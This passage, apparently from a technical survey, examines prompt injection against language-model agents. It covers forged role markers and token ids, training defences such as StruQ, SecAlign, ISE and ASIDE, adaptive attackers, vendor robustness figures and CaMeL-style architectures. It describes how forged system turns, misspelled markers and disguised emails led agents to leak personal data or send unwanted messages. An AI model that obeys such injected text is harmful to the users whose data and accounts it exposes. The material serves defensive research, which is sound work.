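Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B have the largest gaps, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues used any of them in these tests. Both groups worked mainly with Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. Zhan and colleagues also found that text accounts for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and Yang and colleagues found that the token id added nothing to the effect of forged turns on gpt-oss-20b.

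The form of the attack also matters on Qwen3-8B. When Zhan and colleagues forged a short assistant reply followed by a user turn, much like Yang and colleagues' forged turn, every version succeeded about 94% of the time and the gap between versions disappeared. When they forged a system turn followed by the start of an assistant reply, the gap was 18.8 points. On Llama-3.1, the gap was between 54 and 62 points for all three forged blocks they tried.

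Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't explain the gap in their results on it. The id added about 58 points in direct-harm cases but only 0.3 points in the simple text tasks. With the defensive sentence, it added 48.3 points in those same tasks. The gap is probably due to where the attack text was placed. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which a model should treat as data, so the attacker gains a lot if the text appears to be outside that turn. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, where a model will often follow instructions anyway. The defensive sentence makes the user's message more like a tool result.

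The same reasoning could explain why removing the ids from a forged system turn made the attack less effective in one study and more effective in the other. Without a real boundary, the instruction is part of the surrounding turn, which weakens it in a tool result but may strengthen it in a user's message.

The token itself doesn't explain all of a forged marker's force. With reserved ids, a forged system turn succeeded in 98.2% of the agent cases on Llama-3.1 but in only 25.7% of the text tasks, although the blocks had a similar structure. The effect of the marker's appearance also varied. When the markers were encoded as ordinary tokens, a forged turn raised success by 36.5 points in the text tasks, but a similar block did worse than plain role labels in the agent tests. The studies differ in the task, the injected instruction and the position of the attack, and no experiment has changed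 these one at a time. Testing the same forged block and instruction in both a user's message and a tool result, under each encoding, would show how much of the difference comes from position.

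## Training models to keep instructions apart from data

Separate encoding can't stop an injected instruction written in plain English, because the instruction contains no marker to encode. To resist it, a model must learn to follow instructions in some roles and treat text in others only as data. Ordinary chat training teaches this distinction only weakly, so developers add training for it.

### How role markers get their meaning

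Chat fine-tuning starts with example conversations, written by people or by another model. The training software runs each one through the chat template and the tokenizer, so the markers appear in the same places as they will in use. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable.

Developers usually count only the predictions of the assistant's tokens. If $m_t$ is 1 for a token that the assistant should produce and 0 for any other, training reduces the loss

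$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In the 35-id Qwen3 conversation that begins with "Hello assistant", this rule would count about 11 ids: five for the words of the two replies, two for the end-of-turn markers and four for the empty reasoning block. The other 24 are only context. If they counted too, the model would also be trained to write the user's questions.

The model therefore never has to produce the marker that opens a user turn. Training still changes the marker's embedding vector, because the algorithm traces each error in the reply back to everything that influenced it, including the vectors of earlier tokens. The marker acquires meaning to the extent that knowing who is speaking helps predict the reply.

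In ordinary conversations, role markers may not help a model much, because other clues give the same information. The system message comes first and describes the model's job, the user's message asks for something, and a tool result looks like data. A model that relied on these clues and ignored the markers could predict most replies about as well. Training on such conversations also doesn't show the model which clue to follow when they disagree.

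Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes complete replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This can help the model distinguish roles better, but only if the score sometimes depends on who gave an instruction. For example, if none of the training tasks include a web page containing a command, reinforcement learning doesn't directly train the model to ignore such commands.

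### Ranking the roles

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranks the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above the model's own earlier output and the results of tools. The researchers built training examples for cases where instructions from these sources conflict.

Some of the training examples contained instructions that agreed, made by splitting a single request across several roles. For example, "Write a packing list in French" could become a system message asking for French and a user message asking for the list. The target response was a good answer to the original request, so the model learned that it may follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones.

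In the other examples, the instructions conflicted, and the model was trained to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model should summarise the page as though that instruction weren't there.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. The model also became more resistant to some kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but it sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

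GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but OpenAI still ranks roles, and its harmony format has five. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, March 2026) introduced IH-Challenge, a dataset for training models to prioritise the most trusted instructions.

### A separate field for data

Chen, Piet and colleagues designed StruQ (*StruQ*, 2024) for programs such as those that sort emails or summarise reviews. These programs have simpler requirements than a chatbot because the developer writes one instruction and everything else is data.

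StruQ's software puts the instruction and the data in separate fields, with reserved delimiters between them, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. It deletes them even when the user is asking about them, a drawback that Yang and colleagues measured for filters in general.

The model then needs training to treat the fields differently. In some training examples, the data field contains a second instruction, and the target response answers only the first. Sometimes a fake reply comes before the second instruction to make the first task seem finished. Other examples have no second instruction and keep the model useful for normal work.

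StruQ stopped nearly all simple hand-written attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. It did much worse against an attack that searched for effective wording using the model's gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the output. That attack still worked more than half the time on the Llama model.

SecAlign, from an overlapping team, also shows the model the wrong answer. Each training prompt $x$ contains an injection and comes with two replies. The preferred reply $y_w$ follows the developer's instruction, and the rejected reply $y_l$ follows the injected one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *SecAlign*, train the model with a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

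$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the right reply and cuts that of the wrong reply to a quarter, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

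StruQ trains a model only to make the right reply more probable, while SecAlign also trains it to make the wrong reply less probable. SecAlign reports that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were more sophisticated than those in the training data.

### A score for separation

Attack success rates depend on the attack, so they are an awkward general measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that uses harmless requests instead.

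Each test case has an instruction, a text to work on, and a small extra request called a probe. The instruction might be to summarise an article about bridges, and the probe to name the capital of France. Each test case also has a "witness", a word that should appear in the output only if the model carries out the probe, in this case "Paris".

The model answers twice, once with the probe in the instruction and once with it in the data. Let $y_i^I$ and $y_i^D$ be the two replies in case $i$, and $w_i$ the witness. The separation score is

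$$\text{sep} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D}{\text{number of cases with } w_i \in y_i^I}$$

Suppose a model carries out the probe in eight of ten cases when the probe is in the instruction, and in six of those eight it also does so when the probe is in the data. The model kept instructions and data apart in two of the eight, so its score is 25%.

A high score can be misleading by itself. A model that carried out only two of the ten probes when they were in the instruction, and neither of those two when they were in the data, would score 100% despite ignoring eight legitimate requests. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report utility, the share of probes the model carries out when they are in the instruction. Utility would be 80% for the first model and 20% for this one.

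None of the models tested separated instructions from data well. Fine-tuning and changes to the prompt wording either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The probes also contain no persuasive wording, so a model that ignores a stray question about France could still obey a carefully written injection.

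### What models learn instead of roles

A model can pass a separation test by learning the wrong rule. In most training data, the real instruction comes first, so "follow whatever comes first" fits the examples as well as "follow the system message". *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these rules fine-tuned models learn.

Zhan and colleagues report that the models identified roles through shortcuts, such as the type of task and closeness to the start of the text. Both shortcuts could go unnoticed in a test built like the training data. The position shortcut becomes visible when other text comes before the real instruction, because the model then follows the instruction less reliably even though it still has the right role. Ye and colleagues found similar evidence in gpt-oss-20b, where their probes linked system text to the start of the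 sequence.

More varied training examples can stop a model from relying on a particular shortcut. For instance, a developer can swap the tasks between the two roles so that the type of task no longer predicts the role. But the developer has to notice each shortcut first, and removing one may lead the model to another.

Wang and colleagues' repair for position gives the model a clearer signal instead. Every token has a position id as well as a token id, and the numbers normally run on without a break. Their method leaves a gap where the role changes:

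$$p_t = \begin{cases} t & \text{for tokens of the system message} \\ t + d & \text{for tokens of the user's message} \end{cases}$$

If a system message occupies positions 0 to 99 and $d$ is 512, the user's message starts at position 612 instead of 100. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same. The model needs fine-tuning to learn what the gap means, but the gap is present at every boundary of this kind, regardless of the text. Models can evidently learn from such gaps, since Wen and colleagues' length backdoors reacted to them.

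### Marking every token

Two other methods encode each token's role in its embedding vector. With a normal embedding table, the word "delete" starts with the same vector in a system message and in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer its role from the surrounding tokens.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second table with one learned vector for each role. If $E[x_t]$ is the usual vector of token $x_t$, and $S[r_t]$ is the vector for its role $r_t$, the model receives

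$$e_t = E[x_t] + S[r_t]$$

ISE adds a role vector to each token's usual vector. If the usual vector were (0.5, −0.2) and the role vector for data were (0.1, 0.3), the model would receive their sum, (0.6, 0.1). Four roles would add only 16,384 parameters to a model with vectors as long as Qwen3-8B's. Wu and colleagues reported that ISE raised average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75% on a benchmark based on StruQ and up to 18.68% on one based on the instruction hierarchy.

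ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens and leaves those of instructions alone:

$$e_t = \begin{cases} E[x_t] & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to an instruction} \\ R\,E[x_t] & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to data} \end{cases}$$

The rotation $R$ groups the numbers in a vector into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at right angles to the original. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model has to be fine-tuned with it in place.

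ISE learns the distance between roles during training, so the role vectors could end up too small to have much effect on the rest of the model. ASIDE, by contrast, always places a token's data form far from its instruction form. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher separation scores with no loss of usefulness, even though the training data contained no attacks.

With either method, the serving software has to give the model each token's role. The usual pipeline loses that information when a template joins the conversation into one string, so it would need changes. But an attacker can't set a role vector or a rotation by typing text. A forged marker in a web page may still reach the model as a reserved id, but its vector identifies it as data.

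### Comparing the two on released models

Yang and colleagues tested ISE and ASIDE on models that the methods' developers had released. Three checkpoints shared a base model and an instruction-tuning run, and differed only in whether they used ISE, ASIDE or neither. The test used the same text tasks as Yang and colleagues' other work on nameless tokenization. All figures are percentages.

| | Neither | ISE | ASIDE |
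|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Plain injection succeeds | 7.4 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Misspelled marker succeeds | 74.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Forged turn succeeds | 61.1 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Forged turn, nameless tokenization | 60.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Forged system turn succeeds | 98.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Forged system turn, nameless tokenization | 66.6 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

ASIDE blocked almost every attack, but its accuracy on normal tasks was 11.4 points lower. Yang and colleagues describe this loss as a general effect of separation training, although ISE lost only one point. ISE was also a much weaker defence. It stopped most attacks that imitated a marker, but plain injections succeeded about twice as often as they did with no separation method.

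Adding nameless tokenization to an ISE model almost stopped forged user turns from working, but forged system turns succeeded three times as often. Removing the reserved ids had also made forged system turns more successful on models such as Llama-3.1.

The 11.4-point loss conflicts with the ASIDE paper, which found no loss of usefulness. The tasks may explain part of the difference. In the question-answering task, the user's message contains both the passage and the question. If the software marks the whole message as data, a model that has learned not to act on data might ignore the question too. This is only a guess, because Yang and colleagues don't break down the accuracy of these checkpoints by task.

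ASIDE's attack success rates of zero come from 296 test items. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 296 independent items would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Nobody had adapted these attacks to ASIDE, and adapted attacks have been a serious problem for other trained defences.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. Zhan and colleagues, who also cite more recent work by Jia and colleagues, conclude that such attackers often defeat recent defences.

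The original reports may be accurate for the attacks they used. A model trained on injected instructions learns to resist instructions that resemble its training examples, and a fixed test contains mostly instructions of that kind. An adaptive attacker keeps searching for instructions the model doesn't resist, so the adaptive results are better evidence of the risk from a determined attacker.

They probably overstate the danger from a casual attacker. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page often can't see how the model responds, and may get only one chance. Willison discusses an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. Its prompt told it never to reveal passwords, run code or change its own files because of something in an email, so training alone doesn't explain the result.

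Willison thinks the labs' training makes injections much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. Six thousand failed attempts by one group of attackers put a fairly low upper limit on that group's success rate, but someone with a better method might succeed more often.

### From fixed examples to an automated attacker

OpenAI now trains its models using attacks from GPT-Red, an adaptive attacker model that it trained to find successful attacks. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on indirect injections against GPT-5.1, using scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. It found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

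Training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, addresses one weakness of StruQ and SecAlign, whose training attacks came from a few fixed patterns. An automated attacker can change its approach as the model improves. The model may still learn to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in particular, so tests by outsiders are important.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an internal test in which GPT-Red placed malicious instructions in third-party content. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer.

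The external test used 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tool use, and Astra ran with its safeguards on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was about threefold, much less than on GPT-Red's. This could be because some of the training was specific to GPT-Red, but the attacks and settings also differed in other ways. OpenAI says in its card that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had kept out of training, but doesn't mention doing the same for its injection tests.

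### The current figures and why they don't line up

The tests in the following table cover recent models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect, average per query | 0.21% |
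| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect test | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-Red, indirect, average per query | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | the same | 2.09% |

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is the source of the GPT-6 Sol figure and also reports 99.99% robustness against direct attacks. GPT-6 Sol is as resistant as Astra when a user attacks it, but over ten times as likely as Astra to fail when the attack is in a document. The Claude figures come from Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card.

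The tests count different things, so the ratio of Claude Fable 5's 0.41% to GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, or to the 0.21% figure, doesn't measure relative safety. If 0.41% were the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts were independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed about 56% of the time. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model would be far more robust.

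The counting method explains only part of the difference between OpenAI's two results. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's test. The attacks also differed, since Gray Swan selected its attacks from competitions and GPT-Red wrote new ones. A rate from coding tasks doesn't measure how a model behaves while browsing or reading email.

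A filter outside the model can stop an attack that the model would have obeyed. A test with filters on therefore measures the whole service, and is weaker evidence of how well training taught the model to separate instructions from data.

Anthropic also tests its models on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. As of September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model on that benchmark. A shared benchmark would make it easier to compare results across companies, but they would still have to use the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

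*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers ran adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. Those tests are too old to show how Gemini 4 compares with the models in the table.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its own models and Anthropic's under the same conditions and found that Claude 4 was best at handling conflicts between the system message and the user, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. All those models are now several generations old, and handling a conflict between a developer and a user is a different problem from handling a hostile web page.

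TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of the percentages is the chance that a real product will be compromised. That chance also depends on how often attackers try and what the model has permission to do.

Even a single model's results can vary greatly with the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. OpenAI also gave Sol a browsing task in which it could find a simulated message board, with posts that urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure does not show how often Sol would do this in normal use. GPT-6 Astra never followed the instructions, although it engaged with the board in 27% of the trials.

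## Why the line between instructions and data resists enforcement

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but can't guarantee that it never will. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers found a way to prevent entirely.

### What a prepared query does

Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's phone number by name. The unsafe way is to paste the name straight into the text of an SQL command:

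```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early, so the database parses the rest of the name as SQL and reports an error. If an attacker enters a name with valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database runs that SQL.

A prepared query has a slot where the name would go:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The lookup then takes three steps:

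1. The database parses the command with the slot empty, which settles what it will do.
2. The website sends the name separately.
3. The database compares the name with the names in the table.

The parser has finished before the name arrives, so no name can add an operation.

A tokenizer can reproduce the first two steps. With nameless tokenization, the template's control tokens serve as the fixed command, and the user's text fills a slot and can never produce a reserved id. Yang and colleagues call this the only part of prompt injection where a guarantee is possible. The SQL comparison also fits the crashes that Ding and colleagues caused with typed image placeholders, since encoding the user's text separately would have prevented them.

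Step 3 has no equivalent in a language model. The database only compares the name with other names, whereas the model processes a user's message with the same weights as the developer's instructions, and both influence every word of the reply. SQL also has a grammar that determines what counts as a command, which English lacks. "The invoice has to reach Priya by Friday" can be a remark in meeting minutes or a request to an assistant, and the model has to infer which from context.

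In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases and few had protected them. David C warns that the same could happen with prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their applications.

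A model trained to predict the next token can still learn to treat roles differently, and the large effect of reserved ids in some agent tests shows that models do. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), on a report from OWASP, identifies the root cause as the lack of a reliable way to mark tokens as commands or data. ASIDE does mark them, by rotating the vector of every data token, but nobody can guarantee how the model will respond to the mark. Unlike a prepared query, which is safe for every possible name inserted into it, a learned distinction has been tested on only some of the texts an attacker could write.

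### Why a document has to influence what the model does

Even a model that could identify the source of every token would face a harder problem, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. A coding agent has to fix the fault described in a bug report, and a travel assistant has to rebook when an airline emails that a flight is cancelled. If documents could not affect a model's actions, it would be safe from injected instructions but unable to do these tasks.

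Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Do the tasks in Maria's email." One line of the email reads "Send the signed contract to the address below." Whether the assistant should obey depends on facts outside that line:

| Where the line came from | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Maria, the user's manager, wrote it | send the contract |
| a stranger wrote it, using Maria's name | ignore it |
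| a client wrote it, and Maria forwarded the message without comment | ask the user |
| someone who had stolen Maria's password wrote it | ignore it, though the sender's address looks right |

Because the words are the same in all four cases, a filter that checks only the words must give the same answer each time, so it will be wrong in at least one case, however intelligent it is. Checking the sender's address catches a clumsy impostor but not someone using a stolen password. It also doesn't establish what Maria is entitled to ask for, since she may be allowed to see the contract but not the payroll.

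Real attacks exploit this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a follow-up to a meeting and lists plausible office tasks, such as finalising job descriptions. One task is to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system, which the email says the assistant is fully authorised to do. When the user asked for research into the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says catching such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

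Whether separating instructions from data can stop an attack depends on the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Perfect separation would have stopped this attack, because the request did not require the agent to obey any email. It would not help a user who has told the agent to do whatever the emails ask, so OpenAI advises against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

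David C recommends that a model have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The rule is simple and would have prevented the resignation letter. But Maria's tasks may require the user's privileges, such as paying a bill from the user's account. The user then has to approve the payment, or the assistant can't do the job.

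### Keeping the tokens secret

A vendor could also try to keep the text of its control tokens secret. This helps if the service converts typed markers to reserved ids, because an attacker then needs the exact text to produce an id. Wrong guesses also show up in the logs, which David C recommends watching for signs that someone is refining an attack. If a marker leaks, the vendor can assign new text to its id without retraining, because the model receives only the id.

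But keeping control tokens secret mainly protects services that mistakenly search user text for them. If the software encodes messages separately, someone who knows a marker can only imitate its appearance.

The control tokens of open-weight models are public. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole template, and Ding and colleagues' slides show that anyone can find Qwen's tokens in a few clicks on its public model page. A closed vendor can try to keep its tokens secret, but its models can leak them in stray output, as Mistral AI's large model did, and any vendor that runs its model on customers' devices has to ship the tokenizer too.

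An attacker may not need a marker's exact text, since misspelled markers worked almost as well as real ones in Yang and colleagues' simplest tests. On some models, though, the reserved id mattered much more once the system message contained a defensive sentence. Keeping the markers secret could therefore make a real difference to a service that defends its prompts but encodes them badly, although fixing the encoding would give the same benefit without the secrecy.

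It is hard to estimate how long such a secret would last. The nearest evidence concerns system prompts. According to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, the jailbreak researcher Pliny the Liberator published what he described as the model's system prompt within hours of the model's release in September 2026. Control tokens should be harder to extract, because serving software usually removes them from replies.

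### Whether anyone expects a solution

In its post, the NCSC advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that language models may be a poor fit for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. It also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. By March 2026 it expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human employee, but it still recommended limits outside the model. Its analogy is a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the amount. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party and either asks the user or blocks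 the transfer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, when finding a technical fix is OpenAI's job. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's advice about careful prompts than to the refund cap, which works even if the user does nothing.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the problem "far from" solved. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against that model in a browser with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% is a meaningful risk.

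Eight months later, Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios of Anthropic's test. This is weaker evidence of a solution than The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests. On Gray Swan's broader test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. If the true rate in the browser were also 2%, 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successful attacks about 7% of the time.

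In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier takes the figures as evidence of real progress in specific cases but considers prevention impossible in general. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The reader is right that no one has shown prevention to be impossible for every architecture, and the NCSC and OpenAI say only that a full solution is unlikely. But a new architecture wouldn't solve the case of Maria's email, because the missing information isn't in the text.

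### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

If a model can't reliably ignore instructions in a document, a developer can stop the model that reads the document from choosing actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some tasks. For example, an agent that emails this month's invoices to the accounts department can have a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still be sent as an invoice, but instructions inside it can't make the agent send anything else.

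CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is more flexible. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe, it works like this:

1. A planning model reads the request, but no calendar entries, and writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the result and emails it to John Doe.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the calendar text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
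3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the text and returns it as another variable.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags on each variable. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record where a value came from and who may read it, so a policy can block an email to the wrong person.

An instruction hidden in the calendar can change what John Doe reads, but it can't add a second email because the program is written before the second model reads the text.

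#### Security and completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori tracks the source of every value under formally proved rules. Each agent ran 16 tasks three times, but the totals differ because some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
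|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Separating planning from reading stopped most of the attacks, because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never contain. The policy checks stopped the rest but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. That estimate is imprecise because there were only sixteen tasks. With the checks enabled, the 95% interval for CaMeL's completion rate runs from about 11% to 64%.

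Both successful attacks on Randori occurred in the banking version of Maria's email. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori lets its planning model declare in advance that specific untrusted data may be used for an action. Without these declarations the attack failed, but on MiMo-v2.5 the agent completed only 26 tasks instead of 31. Garby and colleagues report that the same case arose in CaMeL's evaluation and was classed as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. They call such cases the "semantic limit" of these defences.

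With its policy checks off, CaMeL also failed when the user told it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The user's request had undone the design, because an attacker who controlled the file could call any tool without changing the program.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter tags a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret value, but not when the program leaves it unchanged because of one. An unchanged, untagged variable can therefore reveal, for example, whether an account balance is above some threshold. Randori's proofs rule out leaks of this kind.

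#### Several agents together

The protection can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack. One agent read a database that contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. That agent and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

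Their fix, multi-CaMeL, works much like a prepared query. Each request between agents has separate fields for the instruction and the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
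| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 13.4 points and reduced successful attacks by at most 1.5 points. The attack figure understates the benefit because it comes from a fixed set of attacks, while CaMeL's restriction on new actions also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Still, a company that looks only at benchmark scores has little reason to accept the lower completion rate.

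The results are worse for agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and another privilege system, Progent, on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task each. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not statistically distinguishable from the rate with no defence. One likely reason is that a shell can run almost any command, so a plan that allows the shell rules out very little. Progent also reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations, and a version with finer control over individual commands might do better.

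CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which notes that CaMeL has to generate whole programs, and these are usually longer than ordinary tool calls. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a column written after April 2026, reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the simpler two-model design it builds on.
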